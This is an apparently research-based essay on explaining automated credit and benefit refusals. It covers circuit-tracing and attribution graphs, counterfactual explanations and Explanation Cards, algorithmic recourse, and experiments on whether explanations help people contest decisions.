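The method's most serious omission for explaining decisions is that it copies the model's attention without explaining it, so a graph can show which information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked B as the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. A bank that asked a language model to choose between "A: approve" and "B: refuse" might likewise get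 a graph that doesn't show why the model chose one over the other.

Nobody can interpret the corrections from the second step, which leaves another gap. They made up almost the whole graph for one request written in scrambled spelling. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can miss cases where the model reached its answer because a feature was suppressed. If a good repayment record normally blocks a refusal, and the applicant's phone prevented the model from registering that record, the graph could omit the feature that mattered because it was inactive.

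### Tracing since 2025

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features, which human experts still did in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Automated labelling matters for a disputed refusal because a bank's own analyst might prefer to label a group of features "device information" when "poor neighbourhood" would be more accurate.

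Access and computing time also limit use of the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose weights are public. A bank that rents a closed model cannot trace it, because the bank never sees the model's internal activity. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces image generators, one graph took 46 minutes on average on one specialised chip, so a thousand decisions would take about 32 days. The time for a language model will be different, but a lender could probably trace a few disputed refusals long before tracing every refusal became practical.

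Researchers have also questioned whether a model has one mechanism for each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that average over many examples and return a single circuit, because they never test whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs for the same concept shared a core of features but otherwise differed between prompts. A bank would therefore have to trace the model's computation on the file of each applicant who asked, rather than trace one typical refusal and reuse the result in every letter.

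Another line of research takes apart the network's own weights, so it needs no substitute model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. To test whether the other pieces are unnecessary, they search for the combinations whose removal would most disrupt the output. The result held up moderately well under a short search, but a longer search found removals that changed the output drastically. The model had 67 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that a graph of which pieces influence which others does not explain the operations the network performs on them.

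Anthropic's most readable method describes a model's internal state in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write these descriptions of another model's state, and a third to reconstruct the state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description contains much of the information in the state. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to discover faulty training data.

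However, the descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king who does not appear in the text. They tend to be right about the general theme, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true. An investigator can use them to decide what to test, but a bank that pasted one into a refusal letter would risk giving an invented reason, as it would with the model's own account.

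### From a full trace to a few reasons

Even if these problems were solved and the bank could trace the phone applicant's refusal completely, she could not read the result. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph, even for simple prompts. Someone would have to shorten the graph before the bank sent it to her, because the full version would fail for the same reason that a bare formula fails in European law.

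Ameisen and colleagues measured what is lost when a graph is shortened by pruning the graph for one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym, to four sizes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the influences in the graph that identified features account for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest of these graphs has 27 nodes, even though its task is much simpler than assessing a loan. By comparison, an American credit notice seldom gives more than four reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could offer descriptions of adjustable length, from a few important parts of the computation to all of it. Readers could then see how much accuracy a shorter description loses, but somebody would still have to choose the length.

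Choosing what to keep brings back the earlier disputes about feature attribution. An attribution graph measures each feature's contribution against the case where that feature is inactive, which is only one possible baseline. The applicant's low income might contribute most to the refusal by that measure, but her phone might contribute most when she is compared with narrowly approved applicants, most of whom also have low incomes. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline for the network's activity by removing pieces of the weights instead, but they still have to decide how small an effect they can ignore. If two factors matter only together, a complete trace will show this, but it won't determine which one to include in a letter with room for only one.

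A trace might still show how the phone changed the decision, which rerunning the model cannot do. For example, it might reveal that the phone activated features for the applicant's ethnic origin, which then pushed the score towards refusal. That would be valuable evidence of discrimination. If no such feature appeared, the reviewer could conclude very little, because the method fails on most prompts. Lindsey and colleagues caution that an audit with their present method would quite possibly miss the computation that mattered.

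No judge in the cases described earlier relied on a trace of a neural network to explain an individual decision, and neither the American rules on credit notices nor Article 86 of the AI Act requires one. The internal evidence in those disputes was readable, such as a formula or source code. A party who offered a trace today would have to defend the substitute model, the labels and the pruning before a court could rely on the diagram. The intervention experiments would be easier to defend because the other side's expert could repeat them on the original model.

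## Do explanations help people contest or reverse a decision?

Even a complete and accurate account of how the phone affected her score helps the applicant only if she can use it. She might want to correct a mistake in her file, argue that the bank should not have refused her on this ground, or change her circumstances and apply again. These aims require different information, so an explanation that suits one may be useless for another.

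### Correcting a mistake in the file

Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have used an outdated figure or the wrong formula. If a counterfactual explanation told her that she would have been approved with a lower ratio, she could work out that her real ratio was already low enough. But if the explanation named a different change, she would learn nothing about the error. The bank could find such mistakes more reliably by showing her the record it used, asking her to check it, and running the model again with the corrected figures.

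*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) adds that applicants usually know only the entries they supplied themselves. A bank also collects records from elsewhere, and these may belong to someone else with the same name. A list of the main factors can help an applicant decide which entries to check first, but the applicant still needs the entries themselves.

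### Challenging the ground of the decision

To challenge the grounds of a decision, a person needs to know that it depended on something improper. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case involved software that used personality tests. The useful counterfactual for him is that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness explained the poor result and was irrelevant to the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

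An employer could also truthfully tell him that he would have got the job with a doctorate, which would give him nothing to complain about. Advice about the next application will usually leave out race, age and other characteristics that an employer or bank must not use, because people can seldom change them. The phone is unusual because the applicant could both buy a new one and object to the bank considering the old one in its decision.

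Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper ground, even if it involves neither the smallest change nor the primary reason. An American credit notice could therefore list the principal reasons correctly and still omit the fact an applicant needs for a complaint. Some improper grounds appear only when several characteristics are changed together. Changing an applicant's race alone or sex alone might leave the refusal in place, while changing both would reverse it. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

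A ground can also be proper in general but wrong for one person. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often causes excess iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your predicted risk would be lower" would help him argue that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knew enough medicine to see why.

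### From a suspicious explanation to a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that standard explanations can justify reversing a decision. Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. They prove that even if she is right to find this absurd, it shows only that the model's estimate is wrong somewhere among similar cases. Her own refusal could still be correct. They reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals and about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. Most models make some errors of this kind, so a bank could agree that the result is absurd and still refuse her.

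Huang and Grote are more optimistic partly because they ask whether the information is enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision, which is a higher standard. An odd explanation can be enough to start a review, and the reviewer can then look for better evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that incorrect data can justify reversing a decision if correcting the data changes the result. They also propose checking whether equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure but with different random choices, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct, and the bank may have no good reason to think that its own model is not one of them. This disagreement is a strong reason to have a person review her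 case, but a weaker reason to approve her, since most of the models would still refuse.

Relevant facts that the model never considered can be more decisive. A student wrongly accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts or the document's version history. She needs to know which facts the model used, so that she can see what is missing, but she doesn't need to know how it works. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, holds that people must understand both how the model works and why it reached the decision before they can contest it. That condition is too strict for Aisha and the student, but it fits someone who suspects discrimination.

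Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this evidence, partly because it lets them express their point of view. The CJEU ruled for CK but did not require a company to train extra models or let applicants run its model.

### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The phone applicant could ask what the result would be with a newer phone, and then without her defaults. The bank would then have less opportunity to choose a counterfactual that suits its own interests. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

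Many applicants would not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have realised that it mattered to the personality test, and the phone applicant has no reason to suspect her phone. Huang and Grote therefore propose that case workers with legal and technical knowledge help people choose their questions. They admit that this removes much of the cost advantage of counterfactual explanations. They also note that people who understand a model can game it, and that already privileged people are best placed to do so.

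### Why correct advice can fail

Someone who wants a different result next time needs to know what she can change and whether the change will still work by the time she has made it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she will reach that balance at 34.

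The bank's counterfactual may be perfectly correct, but it describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000. She will be a different applicant when she returns. Her plan depends on assumptions about the model that Günther and colleagues define as follows:

- **Monotonicity**, or more is never worse. If $14,000 is enough, so is $15,000, and a higher income does no harm.
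- **Stability of the counterfactual**, or the advice survives other changes. There is a range of values around the recommended ones within which the model still approves her, so being 34 makes no difference.
- **Stability around the input**, or similar people get similar advice. Applicants close to her in age, income and savings would also be refused now and approved after making the same change.

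She relies on the first two assumptions when she makes her plan. The third matters if she takes advice from a colleague in a similar position or if her own figures were slightly wrong. Günther and colleagues show that an ordinary model can violate these assumptions. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether people in California had a high income. In the example they plotted, the counterfactual was to work longer hours, but working even longer reversed the favourable prediction.

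In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) identify another problem: a counterfactual gives people a target but not a way to reach it. They want explanations to recommend actions and account for what else those actions would change. Even good advice can become outdated. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that existing methods assume that the model stays fixed and that nothing changes except through the person's actions. If a bank retrains its model while the applicant is saving, it could refuse her at $14,000 even though its original advice was correct. If the bank wants her to rely on the advice, it could promise to honour it until a stated date.

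### What an Explanation Card adds

Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards are meant to make such assumptions unnecessary. The card for the German credit example advises the applicant to save 100 marks. To show that the explanation is stable for similar inputs, it also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

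The researchers could print these limits because the model was a decision tree. Each branch tests one feature, so they followed the branches to the group that contained the recommended applicant and read off the limits. A bank with a neural network would have to find the limits another way.

For an income model, the advice on a second card is that someone with a bachelor's degree should get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice still holds if she works more than 32 hours, but only if her education "does not exceed a master's degree". Few people would guess that a doctorate might undo the result, and without the card they couldn't find out.

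Günther and colleagues prove that stating either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative in their technical sense, while stating monotonicity alone does not. The stable range may still be too narrow to help anyone, but the card at least shows this. They acknowledge that each explanation method and use needs its own design, and they leave it to future work to test whether the cards reduce misunderstanding, though they cite an earlier study in which people found a range of acceptable values easier to understand than a single target.

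### Similar applicants, opposite advice

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method that gives a single explanation can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model. An explanation is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the person can make and that gets her the result she wants. Explanations are robust if a small difference between two people never produces a large difference between their explanations. For some models, explanations that provide recourse will therefore give opposite advice to some similar applicants, who might take it as a sign of error or unfairness if they compare letters.

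Their running example comes from one researcher's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a program accepts a photograph only if the background is at least 10 points darker or lighter than the person, whose brightness is 50, and the user can change the background by at most 12 points. If the background is at 45, he has to darken it to 40, because 60 is out of reach. If it is at 55, he has to lighten it to 60, because 40 is out of reach. As the background moves gradually from 45 to 55, the advice has to jump at some point from "darken" to "lighten". If it changed gradually, it would pass through "leave it as it is", and the program would reject a photograph that the user could have fixed.

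Counterfactuals always show a way to succeed if one is within reach, so a small change in the input can abruptly change the explanation they give. Attribution methods can instead fail to show a way that exists. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods all produced flat maps that gave the user no useful direction, although a darker background would have been enough to get the photograph accepted.

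Both properties are achievable for simple models. In the earlier loan example, where the score is income minus twice the debt, there is always a single nearest approval, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's figures change. More generally, this works when any blend of two approved applicants would also be approved. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options at once. They would prioritize recourse over robustness if they had to choose, which seems right because consistent advice has no value if it doesn't work.

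Explanation Cards are still possible under the theorem. A card needs only some range of similar applicants for whom the same change works, and two people near the point where the advice jumps may both be able to use either change. But given the theorem, a reviewer should not treat conflicting advice to similar people as proof of a mistake. She should test whether both changes work.

### One correct reason out of several

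Advice can also fail when everyone can read the rules. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V tested how language models explain refusals under known rules, like the refusal of the family that had too many assets and owned its home. The decisions followed seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program could calculate exactly which facts were enough for each refusal. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained up to 420 refusals, half of which had more than one reason.

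An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not the person's request, could reverse the decision. When a refusal has several reasons, citing one is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven systems, no single reason was enough for 95 to 100 percent of the refusals with several reasons.

With the standard prompt, the five leading commercial models passed on 92 to 99 percent of the refusals with several reasons, and the eleven smallest open models on 23 to 70 percent. Four open models improved from between 40 and 77 percent to between 89 and 99 percent when they reasoned at length before answering. All groups did worse as the number of independent reasons grew:

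| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, told to name every rule | Open models with extended reasoning | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The failures were hard to notice because the explanations were usually true. Among those that fully covered at least one real reason, 37 percent would have left the person refused even after she fixed everything they cited. Three language models used as judges rated 84 to 89 percent of a sample as correct, and their ratings barely distinguished advice that could work from advice that could not. When Arunkumar V asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97 percent of the time. An office that checks letters automatically should therefore check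 whether acting on the reasons would change the outcome, as well as whether the reasons are true.

The pass rates are generous, because an explanation passed if any change to the cited facts would work, even a change the explanation never suggested. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, following the advice exactly as written succeeded for 8 to 56 percent of explanations, depending on the model. In many benefit refusals no advice could have succeeded, because the refusal rested on facts the person could not change, such as citizenship. This was true of 45 to 86 percent of refusals with several reasons, depending on the programme. These percentages again count possible cases, not real claimants.

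Arunkumar V recommends that agencies name every reason or at least state that more than one applies. This conflicts with the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused borrower. If there are five independent grounds for refusal, a borrower who fixes four is still refused, though a long list may be hard to read. A lender could keep the list short and warn her that other reasons would remain after she fixed the ones listed.

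### Experiments with people

Much less is known about what people do with these explanations. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) studied users directly in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. According to Arunkumar V, people who received standard reason codes found a way to get approved as often as those who received counterfactuals. An ordinary list of reasons may therefore work as well as a more elaborate explanation, but each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

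Arunkumar V gave six language models, acting as readers, 120 refusals that each had several reasons. The models chose changes that addressed every reason in 1 to 4 percent of trials when the explanation named one reason, and in 11 to 96 percent when it named all of them. People might be more suspicious of a single reason than these models were, or less able to use a long list.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports mixed results from earlier studies of counterfactuals. In one study that compared four kinds of explanation for biased and unbiased models, counterfactuals affected people's responses most, though the researchers used few test cases. In another, counterfactuals did no better than other explanations. The paper also describes a study in which people followed an app's advice even when it was incorrect.

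An explanation can also make people more likely to agree even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask each of 120 people at a photocopier for permission to use it first. When the request was for five pages, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, 93 percent if given an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and 94 percent if given a real one. For twenty pages, only the real reason increased agreement. Letting someone copy five pages is a small favor, so the twenty-page result is probably the better guide to how people react to losing a loan or a benefit. Even so, a low number of complaints is not good evidence that an office's letters are informative.

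Reviewers inside the organisation face a similar risk. Arunkumar V cites work by Si and colleagues (2024) in which readers relied too much on wrong explanations, and by Gosciak and colleagues (2026) in which caseworkers followed a chatbot's answers about food assistance. A reviewer can also misread a correct explanation. In one of Günther and colleagues' medical examples, the SHAP values for age were higher for older patients, which suggests that predicted risk rises with age. But raising one patient's age alone lowered his predicted risk. A doctor who relied on the SHAP values could reject a sound prediction or accept a bad one.

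Some explanations may help reviewers resist a biased recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people recruited online made parole decisions unaided, with an AI's help, and with an AI whose output came with an explanation of its bias. The researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But they simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment tested how people respond to information about bias, not whether a real tool would detect bias correctly.

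These tasks probably make explanations look more useful than they are in real appeals. Participants have the relevant information in front of them and know they are supposed to use it. A refused applicant may have only a letter and a deadline, and may need the money too urgently to spend months on a dispute. Parole officials also face pressures that online volunteers do not, such as a backlog of cases and blame if a released prisoner reoffends. A bank or benefits office could get better evidence by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a letter with one reason, every reason, or a copy of their data, and then counting how many in each group found errors, won appeals or succeeded when they reapplied.
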